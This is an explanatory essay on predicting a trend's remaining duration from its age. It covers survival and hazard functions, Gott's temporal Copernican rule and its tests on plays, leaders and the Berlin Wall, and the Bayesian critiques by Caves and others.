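# Predicting How Long a Trend Will Last from How Long It Has Lasted

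## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A trend is growth or decline at a roughly constant percentage rate. The number of transistors on a computer chip and the cost of computer storage followed trends for decades, and the amount of computation that companies use to train AI systems has followed one more recently. Governments, firms and investors plan around trends like these. No real quantity can grow at a fixed percentage rate forever, so any such plan includes a guess about when the trend will end.

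According to two well-known arguments, a trend's age helps predict that date. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, argued in 1993 that a thing of age t has an even chance of lasting at least t longer. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted a long time, such as old books, to last much longer. Other forecasters pay little attention to age and look for whatever will stop the growth, such as a shortage of electricity or money. Comparing these approaches takes a little survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times.

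### Rate and duration

Suppose a quantity has doubled every year for ten years, so it is now 1,024 times its starting level. We want to predict whether it will keep doubling for four more years. If it does, it will grow another sixteenfold. If the growth stops after one year, the quantity will end up at an eighth of the level it would have reached after four.

Forecasters usually plot such a quantity on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling adds the same height and the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. The points then fall on a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, drew the most famous plot of this kind in 1965. According to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023), he had only a handful of data points for the number of components on a chip, and he saw no reason why the rate should change for at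 least ten years. Transistor counts went on doubling about every two years for more than half a century.

Moore made two judgements there, one about the rate and one about how long the rate would hold. Errors in the two can change the forecast by very different amounts. If the quantity in the example turns out to double every 1.1 years instead of every year, it will increase twelvefold in four years instead of sixteenfold, which is a tolerable error. If the trend breaks after a year, the increase is only twofold. The plot is also a much better guide to the rate than to the duration. Ten years of points determine a slope quite closely, but the record of a trend that is still running contains no example of that trend ending, which is the event the forecaster wants to predict. The arguments from age and the arguments from limits are both attempts to make up for that gap.

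### Survival, hazard and remaining lifetime

Let T be the total lifetime of something, such as a person, a machine or a trend. The survival function S(t) is the probability that T is longer than t. It starts at 1 and falls as time passes. The hazard rate λ(t) is the chance per unit of time that the thing ends at t, given that it has lasted until t. *Survival Models*, Rodríguez's Princeton lecture notes, defines the hazard by taking the probability that the end falls in a short interval after t, given survival to t, dividing it by the interval's length, and letting that length shrink to zero.

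Either function determines the other. To last ten years, a thing must last the first year, then the second given the first, and so on, so the chances of getting through each stretch multiply. Over a very short stretch dx the chance of getting through is about 1 − λ(x)dx, which is nearly the same as exp(−λ(x)dx). Multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents, and the result is

S(t) = exp(−Λ(t)), where Λ(t) is the hazard accumulated from time 0 to time t.

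With a constant hazard of 10% a year, the accumulated hazard after ten years is 1, and S(10) is e⁻¹, or about 37%.

The remaining lifetime is the time from the moment of observation until the end. For a thing that has reached age a, the chance of lasting at least s longer is S(a + s) divided by S(a). All the hazard before age a cancels, leaving the exponential of minus the hazard accumulated between a and a + s. The chance that the trend in the example lasts four more years therefore depends only on the hazard accumulated between year ten and year fourteen. If that hazard adds up to 0.2, the chance is 82%, and if it adds up to 1, the chance is 37%. The trend's first ten years matter only if they are evidence about the size of the hazard in the next four.

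For these methods to apply, Rodríguez requires the end to be a "well-defined event", such as death. A trend may slow down over several years, so that two people looking at the same plot would date its end differently. We assume for now that they can agree on a date.

### A person, an atom and a book

Human life is a familiar example of a rising hazard. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) follows a hypothetical group of 100,000 newborns through life under the death rates of 2024. Their risk of dying within the year is 0.07% at age 20, 0.22% at 40 and 0.53% at 54. Because the hazard rises, the average time left shrinks, from 59.7 years at age 20 to 41.0 at 40, 19.7 at 65, 6.7 at 85 and 2.2 at 100. Of the 84,133 who reach 65, 78,082 reach 70, so the chance of living another five years at 65 is 93%. It is 59% at 85 and 21% at 95.

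Even for humans, the expected total lifespan rises with age, though the expected remainder falls. A newborn in the table can expect to live to 79.0, a person of 65 to 84.7 and a person of 85 to 91.7, because survivors have already escaped the earlier deaths that lower the newborn's average. It is easy to confuse the total with the remainder when arguing about trends. The human hazard also falls at first, from 0.55% in the first year of life to about 0.01% at age ten, before it climbs.

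A radioactive atom does not wear out. Suppose its half-life, the time within which it has an even chance of decaying, is five years. An atom that formed this morning has a 50% chance of lasting five more years. An atom that formed ten years ago had only a one in four chance of lasting this long, but its chance of lasting five more years is also 50%. The hazard is constant, at about 14% a year, and S(t) is exponential. Statisticians call such a lifetime memoryless, because the time already elapsed does not affect the chance of lasting any given time longer. For someone who knows the half-life, knowing the atom's age as well does not improve the prediction.

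Books seem to work the other way round. Ord (2023) opens *The Lindy Effect* by asking which of two books is likelier to go out of print first, one that has been in print for three years or one that has been in print for three hundred. Most people would say the newer one. Suppose publishers drop 40% of their remaining titles in each of the first three years, 10% a year from then until year ten, and 2% a year after that. A new title then has a 17% chance of being in print five years later. A title that has lasted three years has a 59% chance of lasting five more, and one that has lasted ten years has a 90% chance. The hazard falls, so the expected remaining time in print grows with age. The books themselves need not become sturdier over time. Ord points out that a population can show a falling hazard simply because its weaker members drop out early.

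Evidence on real books fits this pattern only loosely. According to a press account quoted on the weblog jmason.ie (2013), publishers stop selling most books within a few years, and a book from Chester Arthur's presidency, in the 1880s, is more likely to be in print today than one from Ronald Reagan's, a century later. But Heald (2014) studied which titles Amazon sells as new copies and found disproportionately many from before 1923. American books from before that date were in the public domain, so any publisher could reprint them. Some of the old books' advantage therefore comes from expired copyright rather than lasting appeal.

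People disagree about which of these a trend resembles, and there is a case for each. Growth that uses up a fixed stock, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect, is like a person, more likely to end the older it gets. Growth that only a war or a sudden change in the law could interrupt, with the same small chance each year, is like the atom. And if some trends rest on solid foundations while others are flukes, most of the flukes will have broken by year ten, so a trend that has lasted that long is like an old book. The choice greatly affects the forecast. Suppose that the trend in the example has a 10% chance of ending in the coming year. If that risk stays the same, the chance of four more years is 66%. If it doubles every year, the chance is 9%, and if it halves every year, 82%. The ten points on a straight line are compatible with all three.

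### Updating on survival

A forecaster who has some idea of how long trends last can combine it with the age of a particular trend. The probabilities the forecaster gives to the trend's possible lifetimes before considering its age are called the prior, and the probabilities updated for its age are called the posterior.

A forecaster might regard 100 earlier trends as comparable to a new one. Forty of them lasted five years, thirty lasted twelve, twenty lasted twenty, and ten lasted forty. Before learning anything about the new trend, the forecaster gives it a 30% chance of lasting more than fourteen years. The forecaster then learns that it is ten years old and still going, which rules out the forty short-lived cases. Rescaling the probabilities of the remaining sixty so that they sum to one gives 50% for a lifetime of twelve years, 33% for twenty and 17% for forty. The chance of lasting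 beyond year fourteen has therefore risen from 30% to 50%. This is again S(14)/S(10), or 0.30/0.60, and Arias and colleagues do the same calculation when they divide survivors at 85 by survivors at 20.

The trend's age rules out lifespans shorter than ten years, and the prior determines how likely each remaining lifespan is. If forty of the hundred trends had still lasted five years, but fifty-five had lasted twelve and only five had lasted forty, the same ten-year-old trend would have had a chance of five in sixty, or about 8%, of lasting forty years.

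Updating can also make age informative when the hazard never changes. Suppose the atom's half-life is either two years or ten, and both seem equally likely. The chance of lasting five years from the start is then 44%, the average of 18% and 71%. An atom with the short half-life would have a 1 in 32 chance of surviving ten years, while one with the long half-life would have a 1 in 2 chance. If the atom does survive ten years, the long half-life becomes sixteen times as probable as the short one, and the chance of five more years rises to 68%. As Ord says of such a case, the change is in the observer, not the atom. This matters for the dispute above because nobody knows a trend's hazard rate the way physicists know a half-life. Even if that rate is constant, like the atom's, a forecaster could still have reason to expect a trend to last longer the older it is, as with the book.

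Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, show how much the best prediction depends on the prior. To test whether ordinary people's guesses match the best statistical ones, they worked out the best guess of the total for several everyday quantities. Human lifespans cluster around 75 years, so the best guess for a man of 18, 39 or 51 is much the same, about 75. Film takings follow a power law, in which most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums, so the best guess is a fixed multiple of the takings so far, about one and a half: $60 million for a film that has made $40 million, and $9 million for one that has made $6 million. The reigns of the pharaohs follow a third curve, for which the best guess adds the same number of years (about six and a half, on their estimate of the curve) whether the pharaoh has ruled for three years or twenty-three. Applying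 the film rule to lifespans gives absurd predictions, such as that a girl of ten will die at 15 and a man of 75 will live to 112.

Their calculation adds one step to cutting off and rescaling. They assume that an observer is equally likely to meet a man at any moment of his life, so any particular age is less probable in a longer life, and they therefore divide the weight of each possible lifetime by its length. If the same is done with the hundred trends, the thirty cases of twelve years count for 2.5, the twenty cases of twenty years for 1, and the ten cases of forty years for 0.25, and the chance of passing year fourteen drops from one in two to one in three. Whether this step is right depends on how the forecaster came to be looking at the trend at that moment.

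### Age and limits

Scott Alexander names two possible sources for the prior, or the hazard over the next four years, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post about AI forecasts. (A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out like exponential growth and then flattens.) One source is an understanding of the process behind the trend. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can work out roughly when the epidemic will slow down. Engineers can do something similar for aircraft because each type of engine has a top speed, though the airspeed record kept rising for as long as better types of engine replaced the old ones.

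In the example, this sort of knowledge concerns a ceiling, a level that the quantity cannot pass. If the ceiling is eight times the present level, only three more doublings are possible, so the trend cannot last another four years, whatever its age. If the ceiling is a thousand times the present level, almost ten doublings are possible, so the ceiling will not stop the trend within four years, although something else might.

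The other source is the trend's age, which Alexander uses when the process is a mystery. The forecaster then has no list of a hundred comparable trends and no ceiling to measure, and needs a way to get from "it has lasted ten years" to a probability without them.

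## Gott's argument from a random moment of observation

In the summer of 1969, Richard Gott had just graduated from Harvard and was travelling in Europe before starting graduate work in astrophysics at Princeton. He visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and wondered how long it would last. Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning*, an article for New Scientist, that he had no special knowledge of East-West relations. He knew the Wall's age, and he knew that the timing of his visit had nothing to do with its history, because he was there on holiday.

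Gott reasoned that there was an even chance he was seeing the Berlin Wall during the middle half of its life. If he was at the start of the middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life had passed and three quarters remained, so its future would be three times as long as its eight-year past, or 24 years. If he was at the end, its future would be a third as long as its past, or two years and eight months. He told a friend that there was a 50% chance the Wall's remaining life would fall between those two figures. It came down in November 1989, twenty years later.

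### The argument step by step

Gott (1993) published the general version in Nature on 27 May 1993. He took the main assumption from cosmology, where astronomers since Copernicus have successfully supposed that the Earth, the Sun and our galaxy do not occupy a special place. He argued that this works because there are few special places and many ordinary ones, so an observer is probably in an ordinary one. Gott extended the assumption to moments in time, and this extension is now known as the temporal Copernican principle.

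Let t be the thing's age when observed, T its total lifetime and R its remaining lifetime, so that T = t + R. Gott's "delta-t argument" has four steps.

1. The moment of observation is not a special moment in the thing's history.
2. The age t is therefore equally likely to be any fraction of the total T. The observer is as likely to arrive between 10% and 20% of the way through as between 80% and 90%.
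3. For any probability f, there is therefore a chance f that the moment falls in the middle fraction f of the lifetime. This means that t lies between (1 − f)/2 and (1 + f)/2 of T.
4. If t is at the upper end of that range, R is (1 − f)/(1 + f) times t. If t is at the lower end, R is (1 + f)/(1 − f) times t. So, with probability f, the remaining lifetime lies between (1 − f)/(1 + f) and (1 + f)/(1 − f) times the age.

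With f = 0.5, the two multiples are 0.5/1.5 and 1.5/0.5, which gives the interval Gott used in Berlin, from one third of the age to three times the age. For the Nature paper he preferred 95%, the usual scientific standard. The multiples are then 0.05/1.95 and 1.95/0.05, so the future duration is between 1/39 of the past duration and 39 times the past duration. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, counts the end as the disappearance of either the thing or everyone who could observe it, whichever comes first.

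A forecaster usually wants to know the chance that something will last at least a given time longer, which takes a one-sided version of the same reasoning. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, gives a short derivation. A thing will last at least Y times its present age longer only if the present moment falls within the first 1/(1 + Y) of its life. If all moments are equally likely, the probability of that is

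P(R ≥ Yt) = 1/(1 + Y).

This formula is Gott's rule. For Y = 1, there is an even chance that the future will be at least as long as the past, so the median remaining lifetime equals the present age. For Y = 9, the chance that the future will be at least nine times as long as the past is one in ten. These chances shrink so slowly as Y grows that the average remaining lifetime is infinite, so the median is the more useful summary.

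The rule uses no information about the trend except its age. For the ten-year-old trend in the previous section, it gives a 71% chance (1/1.4) of at least four more years, a 50% chance of at least ten more and a 10% chance of at least ninety more. The 95% interval for the remaining duration runs from about three months to 390 years.

Caves (2000) works out in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that Gott's rule assumes a hazard rate equal to one divided by the age. A thing ten years old has a hazard of 10% a year, which falls to 5% if it reaches twenty. The rule therefore treats everything like the old book in the previous section, rather than like the person or the atom.

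### What Gott does and does not apply it to

The Berlin Wall stood for 28 years, and Gott saw it when 29% of that time had passed, just inside the middle half. This is about as much evidence for the rule as one correct call of a coin toss. Gott also published the forecast only after it had come true, and people rarely write up casual guesses that fail.

Gott excludes some cases. The formula could not forecast the length of a marriage from a friend's wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. It cannot forecast the future of the universe either, because intelligent observers appeared only long after the Big Bang and so see only part of the universe's history. He agrees that where there are records of how long similar things have lasted, as there are for human lives, the records give better predictions.

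Gott would apply the formula to a marriage already under way on an arbitrary date. He tried it on Prince Charles and Princess Diana, who had been married for 11.8 years when his paper came out and divorced 3.3 years later. He would not apply it at a wedding, because the guests are seeing the marriage at its start. People seldom examine a trend on an arbitrary date, and a forecaster who takes one up because it has just made the news is in much the same position as a wedding guest.

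Gott's most disputed use of the rule concerns the human species. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, which gives a 95% interval of 5,100 to 7.8 million more years. Gott points out that the implied total is similar to the lifespans of other species, such as the 1.6 million years of *Homo erectus* and the average of two million for mammals. Caves objects that a species survives by adapting to its surroundings, and that no universal statistical rule can replace knowledge of how it does so. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* lists several rebuttals to a related argument that counts births instead of years, including that an early human who reasoned this way would have badly underestimated how long the species would last. Someone who applied Gott's rule when the species was a thousand years old would have been 97.5% sure that it would die out within 39,000 years.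 A supporter can reply that this person lived in the first 2.5% of human history, and that the rule isn't meant to work for people who did.

### The plays and the world leaders

Gott could not wait to see when the human species would end, so he tested his method on things that end sooner. On the day the Nature paper appeared, he found 44 Broadway and Off-Broadway shows listed in the New Yorker. He telephoned every theatre to ask how long its show had been open, and then recorded when each show closed.

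Thirty-six shows had closed by November 1997, and 40 by the time of Gott's 2007 paper, all within their 95% intervals. *Marisol* had been open for seven days and ran for ten more, while *Cats* had been open for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663. Among the shows whose figures he gives, *Kiss of the Spider Woman* came closest to missing. It had been open for 24 days, so its upper limit was another 936 days, and it ran for another 765. The most recent tally is in an article quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *Please remember to return your library books before then* (2017). By 2016, 42 of the 44 shows had closed within their limits and two were still running. Those two had already passed their lower limits, and if either had been open for five years in 1993, it would have to run until 2188 to exceed its upper limit.

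A 95% interval should fail about twice in 44 tries. Even if the rule is exactly right, there is a 12% chance of no failures in 42 tries, so seeing none is not surprising. But this result cannot distinguish an interval that works 95% of the time from one that works 99% of the time.

Gott ran a larger test on all 313 heads of state and heads of government of independent countries in power on 27 May 1993. By July 2003 the interval had held for 295 of them and failed for 17, with one case undecided, a success rate of 94.55% among the decided cases. He counted a case as decided if the leader could exceed the upper limit only by staying in office past the age of 100. The 17 failures are close to the 16 or so expected from a true 95% interval.

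Gott also cites evidence that does not depend on his formula. In *Of Time and Power*, Bienen and van de Walle studied 2,256 leaders and concluded that the time a leader had already spent in power was the most reliable predictor of how much longer that leader would stay. Their finding supports the general idea that time in power helps predict political survival, but it does not show that the relationship is the one in Gott's rule.

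### Wide intervals are easy to satisfy

When Gott's paper came out, Britain's Conservative Party had been in government for 14 years. Three mathematicians at the University of Southampton used the formula to estimate, with 95% confidence, that it would stay in power for another 4.3 months to 546 years. Voters removed it 3.6 years later, and Gott lists the forecast among his successes. For Queen Elizabeth II, one of the 313 leaders, the formula gave an upper limit of about 1,600 more years on the throne.

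Caves attributes the rule's apparent success to the width of its intervals. His example is the journal Nature, which was 123 years old in 1993. Gott gave it a 95% chance of continuing for between 3.15 and 4,800 more years. It passed the lower limit in 1996, and nobody expects it to pass the upper one. Caves argues that anyone could have had the same success by choosing a similarly wide interval without any analysis.

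Gott defends his method by arguing that an interval can be wide and still correct. He compares it to an X-ray telescope that places a source somewhere inside a large box on the sky. If a better telescope later places the source inside a smaller box, the first result is still correct. Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days when the paper appeared, and the formula predicted that he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more days. Using the terms of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the two-term limit, the election calendar and the chances of re-election, death or removal narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the paper appeared. All three intervals were correct, as Gott says, but the first was too wide to be of much use for planning.

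As a more demanding check, Caves proposes looking at the high probabilities the rule gives to very long futures. The rule gives Nature a 50% chance of publishing for at least another 123 years after 1993, a 20% chance of at least another 492 and a 10% chance of at least another 1,107. He compares these figures with those from two other assumptions. The first is that the journal has a constant one in sixty chance of closing each year, on the view that an institution's management and people's loyalty to it change over roughly a human lifetime. The second is a compromise in which the yearly chance of closing falls as the journal ages, but only in inverse proportion to the square root of its age.

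| Further years of publication after 1993 | Gott's rule | Constant hazard | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 or more | 50% | 13% | 31% |
| 492 or more | 20% | 0.03% | 3% |
| 1,107 or more | 10% | about 1 in 100 million | 0.2% |

Caves does not insist on either alternative, but he argues that a journal, like most human institutions, has some natural time scale that a forecast should take into account. The alternatives barely differ from Gott's rule over short periods, so Gott's tests could not distinguish them. The journal was still publishing in 2026, 33 years on. The probability of its lasting that long was 79% under Gott's rule, 70% under the compromise and 58% under the constant hazard. It would take centuries for one journal's survival to show which forecast is right.

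Caves checked that the musical *Cats* was still running on 30 November 1999, after 6,263 days. Under Gott's rule, it then had a one in five chance of running for at least another 68.6 years. It closed 285 days later, and the probability of it closing that soon was about 4% under the rule. One show cannot refute a probability, but Caves had specific reasons to doubt the long run. Over ten to thirty years, public taste changes and nearly everyone in the production leaves.

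The rule can err in the other direction for young things. *Against the Copernicans* (2007), a post on the philosophy and politics weblog Crooked Timber, also used the even-odds prediction rather than the factor of 39. The World Wide Web was about 15 years old in 2007, so Gott's formula gave it less than an even chance of surviving until around 2025. The post invited anyone who believed this to bet on it. The Web did survive, but this is only weak evidence against the formula, which had given its survival a probability of nearly one half. The stronger objection is that in 2007 almost nobody who knew anything about the Web would have put its chances so low.

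Gott's rule predicts too short a remaining life for the young and too long a one for the old, but it still passes his test when applied to human lives. It gives a 20-year-old an even chance of dying before 40, though few Americans do. It gives a 95-year-old a 95% chance of reaching 100, compared with 21% in the American life table. Yet Gott calculates from worldwide population and death statistics that the 95% interval would be right for 96% of all the people alive on the day his paper came out. The interval is so wide that it fails only for the very young and the very old, who make up a small share of a population of all ages. It can therefore be right for about 95% of such a group even when the rule's probabilities are badly wrong for most of its members.

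Caves tried to get Gott to bet on forecasts for individuals. Because people live too long for a convenient wager, he used dogs. In late 1999 he asked members of his physics department at the University of New Mexico for their pets' birth dates, and he had the details of 24 dogs notarised. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching twice its current age. Caves picked the six dogs that were over ten years old and offered to bet $1,000 on each that it would not. He gave Gott two-to-one odds, so if the rule was right, Gott could expect to win $3,000 and had only an 11% chance of losing money overall.

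Gott refused, saying "I don't do bets." In the spring of 2008 Caves contacted the owners and learned that all six dogs had died before reaching twice the age they were when he proposed the bets, so he would have won $6,000.

All 24 dogs were still alive four months after Caves made his list, so every one had passed its lower limit. Gott expected the formula to be right for at least 22 of them, because only the puppies Brandy and Koko might outlive their upper limits. He argued that Caves should not have singled out the oldest dogs, which are "special by definition", because the rule is for a dog chosen at random from the whole list. But a forecaster who asks how long a particular trend will last already knows how old it is, just as the owner of a twelve-year-old dog does.

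## What happens to the argument when the age is known

Gott's answer about the dogs was partly right. His rule is safe if nobody looks up a dog's age, because about half the dogs on any such list are in the first half of their lives. Caves argues that the temporal Copernican principle supports nothing beyond that. He imagines a fan at a Chicago baseball game who announces that half the crowd is in the first half of life, which bores everyone. The fan then tells the parents of a one-month-old baby that, according to Gott, it has a 2.5% chance of dying before tomorrow's game, and they call security. Both announcements rest on Gott's rule, but only the second starts from a known age.

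In another of his examples, kidnappers lock a man in a room and tell him that at some point in the next 24 hours they will start a timer, and that poison gas will fill the room 30 minutes later. They drug him, and he wakes to find the timer ticking. If it has no display, he can treat every moment of its 30 minutes as equally likely, so he has an even chance of at least 15 minutes more. Suppose instead that a display shows the timer has run for 20 minutes. Gott's rule gives him a two in three chance of more than ten minutes, and a 95% interval from 31 seconds to 13 hours. But he knows the timer runs for 30 minutes, so once he can read the display he knows he has exactly ten left, and it makes no difference that he woke at a random moment.

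Forecasters seldom know the total. At best they have a prior for it, and Gott doesn't mention one in his 1993 argument. He starts from the probability that the age is a certain fraction of a given total, and ends with the probability that the total is a certain multiple of a given age. These are different probabilities, just as nearly all lottery winners have bought a ticket but hardly any ticket buyers win. Deriving the second from the first requires Bayes's theorem, and therefore a prior. P. Buch made this objection in a letter to Nature in 1994. Caves agrees, but thinks Buch's own Bayesian version, which Gott endorsed, contains a subtler mistake.

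### Finding a trend running, then learning its age

Caves says the mistake is to assume that the observer finds the thing in progress. He restates the Copernican principle for an observer who does not yet know whether there is anything to see. In this version, the thing is equally likely to begin at any time within some very long period, and its likely duration does not depend on when it begins. A random moment in that period will usually fall before the thing begins or after it ends. Even the kidnapped man, waking at a random moment of the day, had only about a 2% chance of finding the timer running.

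A trend that lasts forty years is eight times as likely to be running on a random date as one that lasts five, so finding a trend in progress shifts the odds towards long durations, in proportion to their length. Learning the trend's age shifts them back. For example, every trend that lasts at least ten years passes through its tenth year exactly once. If a trend is known to be running, the chance of catching it in that year is one in twelve if it lasts twelve years and one in forty if it lasts forty. The observer therefore multiplies the weight of each duration by its length and then divides by the same length, so the two adjustments cancel for all durations of at least ten years.

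The hundred past trends used earlier to explain updating show the cancellation in numbers.

| Lifetime of trend | All 100 trends | Found running, age unknown | Found running at age ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 40% | 15% | 0% |
| 12 years | 30% | 26% | 50% |
| 20 years | 20% | 29% | 33% |
| 40 years | 10% | 29% | 17% |

The last column matches what the forecaster got earlier by crossing out the five-year trends and rescaling the rest. Caves proves that, for any prior, once the age is known the posterior is the prior cut off at the present age and rescaled, and the random moment of observation has no effect on it. He adds that a consistent forecaster could hardly reach a different result. The prior already contained a judgement about how much longer the trend would last if it reached age ten, and learning that it did is no reason to revise that judgement.

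Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994) had found the same cancellation some years earlier in the related argument that counts human births. *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* illustrates it with two roads, one with 20 houses and the other with 200. A house chosen at random from all 220 has a 91% chance of being on the long road. If we then learn that it is the tenth house from the north end of its road, the chance falls to 50%, because each road has exactly one tenth house.

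Griffiths and Tenenbaum's added step, dividing each lifetime's weight by its length, is only half of a correction. Whether it belongs in a forecast depends on where the prior came from. If the hundred trends were compiled by listing each one once, the forecaster should only drop those that ended before year ten, and a ten-year-old trend has an even chance of passing year fourteen. If they were instead compiled by picking a few random dates and listing the trends running on them, long trends would be over-represented. Dividing by length would then be right, and the chance would be one in three.

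Gott's rule holds in the third column, where the trend's age is unknown. Such a trend has an even chance of lasting as long again, whatever the mixture of lifetimes. But that chance is an average over ages with quite different prospects. In this mixture, a two-year-old trend is certain to double its age, a four-year-old trend has a 60% chance of doing so, and a thirty-year-old trend has none. Turning the rule into a date requires knowing the age, and anyone who knows the age should use the figure for that age instead.

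### The two priors behind Gott's rule

Gott's rule might still be a good forecast for some other reason. By Caves's result, whether it is depends entirely on the prior, so the next step is to find a prior that leads to the rule.

In his 1994 reply to Buch, Gott chooses a prior that gives each possible total T a weight proportional to 1/T. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys prior, and it favours no particular scale, since a total between one and two years gets the same weight as one between 100 and 200 years. Gott then divides by T, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum do, so the weight becomes 1/T². Ruling out totals shorter than the age t and rescaling gives a posterior density of t/T² for every T above t. The chance that the total exceeds (1 + Y)t is the area under this curve beyond that point. That area is t divided by (1 + Y)t, or 1/(1 + Y), which is Gott's rule.

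Caves gets the same result without dividing, by starting from a prior proportional to 1/T² and cutting it off at t. This prior is much more pessimistic, making a total between one and two years a hundred times as probable as one between 100 and 200 years. The two methods agree because multiplying 1/T² by T gives 1/T, the Jeffreys prior in Gott's version. The Jeffreys prior describes the totals of things found in progress, and Caves's prior describes the totals of all such things, found or not.

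Mixing the two produces very different forecasts. Someone who starts from 1/T² and also divides by T gets a median of about four more years for a ten-year-old trend, instead of ten more. Someone who starts from 1/T and doesn't divide gets no forecast, because the weights on very long totals add up to infinity.

Neither prior is a proper probability distribution, even before it is cut off, because its weights have no finite sum. Buch thought this made Gott's rule unreasonable. Gott replied that it did not matter because the posterior adds up to one, and Caves agrees with Gott on this.

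Caves himself objects to what the prior assumes. The 1/T² prior is the only one for which the forecaster's knowledge of a thing in progress stays the same when its past and future are both stretched by the same factor. A forecaster who gives a ten-year-old trend a 71% chance of four more years must also give a ten-minute-old process a 71% chance of four more minutes, and a ten-century-old one a 71% chance of four more centuries. Caves accepts the rule, and even calls it "your best bet", for someone who cannot name any length of time that matters to the thing, past or future. Anyone who does know such a length, which for a trend can come from a known ceiling, should put it into the prior.

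### An atom, a birthday and a baseball team

Caves tests the rule on things whose time scales nobody disputes. One example is an atom known to have been excited 15 minutes ago, in a state that lasts 20 minutes on average and has a constant chance of decaying. Gott's rule gives it a 20% chance of lasting at least another hour. The correct figure is 5%, whatever the atom's age. The rule's median, 15 more minutes, is close to the true median of about 14, but only because the atom is about that old. If it were two hours old, the rule's median would be two more hours, while the true median would still be about 14 minutes.

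His next case is a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday. The 95% interval for her remaining life runs from 1.3 years to 1,950 years. The same rule gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150, though no one is known to have reached 123. People may find these chances harder to accept than the wide interval. Anyone making a forecast for a particular woman would take into account the human lifespan, which sets the time scale here.

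Institutions and teams have less definite time scales, but Caves thinks these still matter. In June 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won baseball's World Series since 1908. Gott's rule gave them an even chance of going at least another 99 years without a title. If each of the 30 clubs had the same chance every year, the probability of that would be 3.5%. Caves argues only that players, managers and owners all change in much less than 99 years, and doesn't claim that equal chances are the right model. The Cubs won in 2016. Gott's rule had given them about an 8% chance of winning that soon, compared with 26% under equal chances, so the result favours the equal-chance model, though one title is not enough to decide between them.

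### Replies to the critique

Part of Gott's defence is that critics read him too broadly. In 1994 he agreed that his method does not apply to an atom with a known decay rate, but held that it does if the rate is unknown and the observer has a vague Jeffreys prior for it. He argued that speculation alone is unlikely to produce a "smarter" prior. He also argued that any intelligent observer could adopt the vague prior, and that its results must agree with the Copernican principle to be correct for all of them.

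The philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland published a longer defence in 2006, *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, but they reject that last argument as circular because it can persuade only someone who already accepts the Copernican principle. They prefer an argument by the physicist E. T. Jaynes that the Jeffreys prior is the only one you can use if your predictions should not depend on when you make them or on whether you measure in minutes or years. Caves also relies on Jaynes, but he applies the change of scale to past and future together once the thing is known to be in progress, and so arrives at 1/T².

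Monton and Kierland also check that the rule is consistent with itself. Under the rule, a 10-minute-old process has a 1/2 chance of reaching 20 minutes and a 1/4 chance of reaching 40. If it reaches 20, the updated chance of reaching 40 is 1/2, which is also what the rule gives when applied afresh to a 20-minute-old process.

Monton and Kierland's central example is a park full of geysers, visited by someone who doesn't know how long geysers erupt. One geyser has been erupting for ten minutes and another for years. Most people would expect the older eruption to go on longer, and would be astonished if it stopped just as they arrived. Monton and Kierland call this change of expectation a "Gott-like shift". They use it against the philosopher Elliott Sober, who thinks that claims about how past duration relates to future duration need empirical support, and that biologists without data on a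 species should collect some. Monton and Kierland answer that data are not always available, and that a forecast may be needed before they are. They concede that Sober's refusal to guess is logically consistent, but on his view a visitor should be no more surprised to see a million-year-old eruption end than one that began seconds ago.

The geyser example is persuasive partly because people suspect that an old geyser has a big reservoir. Monton and Kierland recognise the same danger in Gott's examples. Gott notes that of the Seven Wonders standing when the ancient list took shape, only the oldest, the pyramids, still stands. The natural explanation is that the pyramids are very solidly built, which is a good reason to expect them to last. But this reasoning infers future effects from a cause, and the delta-t argument makes no use of causes. The equivalent for a trend would be to find out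 what has kept it going and whether that will continue.

A different geyser example shows the source of the disagreement with Caves. Suppose that all geysers erupt for the same length of time, either an hour or a year, and a tour bus passes one that has been erupting for ten minutes. Monton and Kierland take this as evidence for an hour. If eruptions last an hour, one in six current eruptions will be under ten minutes old, but if they last a year, only about one in 53,000 will be. This reasoning is sound if the bus was sure to pass an erupting geyser either way. But suppose the bus stopped at one particular spot, where a single eruption was due at an unknown time. A year-long eruption would then have been 8,760 times as likely as an hour-long one to be under way, which exactly offsets the evidence from its age.

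A forecaster who knows only the age of one running trend, and who was certain to find some trend to study, can reasonably take a young age as a sign that trends of this kind are short. A forecaster with good records of completed trends should use only those that lasted at least as long as the current one has, as Caves recommends.

The philosopher John Leslie, who developed the argument from human births, considered and rejected the cancellation before Kopf and colleagues published it. The cancellation works only if people assume that they were more likely to exist in a longer human history. Leslie objected that this treats us as if we had once been souls hoping for bodies. Even if his reply works for the human species, it does not help with the Berlin Wall, because Gott would have existed in 1969 with or without a wall and could have arrived in Berlin to find none.

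Monton and Kierland usefully extend Gott's warning about weddings. They imagine a park ranger who takes visitors to see a geyser at the one moment in its eruption when it shoots purple liquid. Although the moment is special, the visitors can still use the geyser's age because they have no idea whether it comes early or late in an eruption. Wedding guests can't use a marriage's age this way because they know they are seeing it early.

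They ultimately defend a weaker claim than Gott's rule. For a marriage, they would use what is known about marriages, and they still expect a couple who have been together for years to outlast a couple who married a few weeks ago. Caves's analysis allows this kind of shift whenever the prior produces it, but it also allows the reverse, as with people in old age, or no shift, as with the atom.

### Balanced errors and large errors

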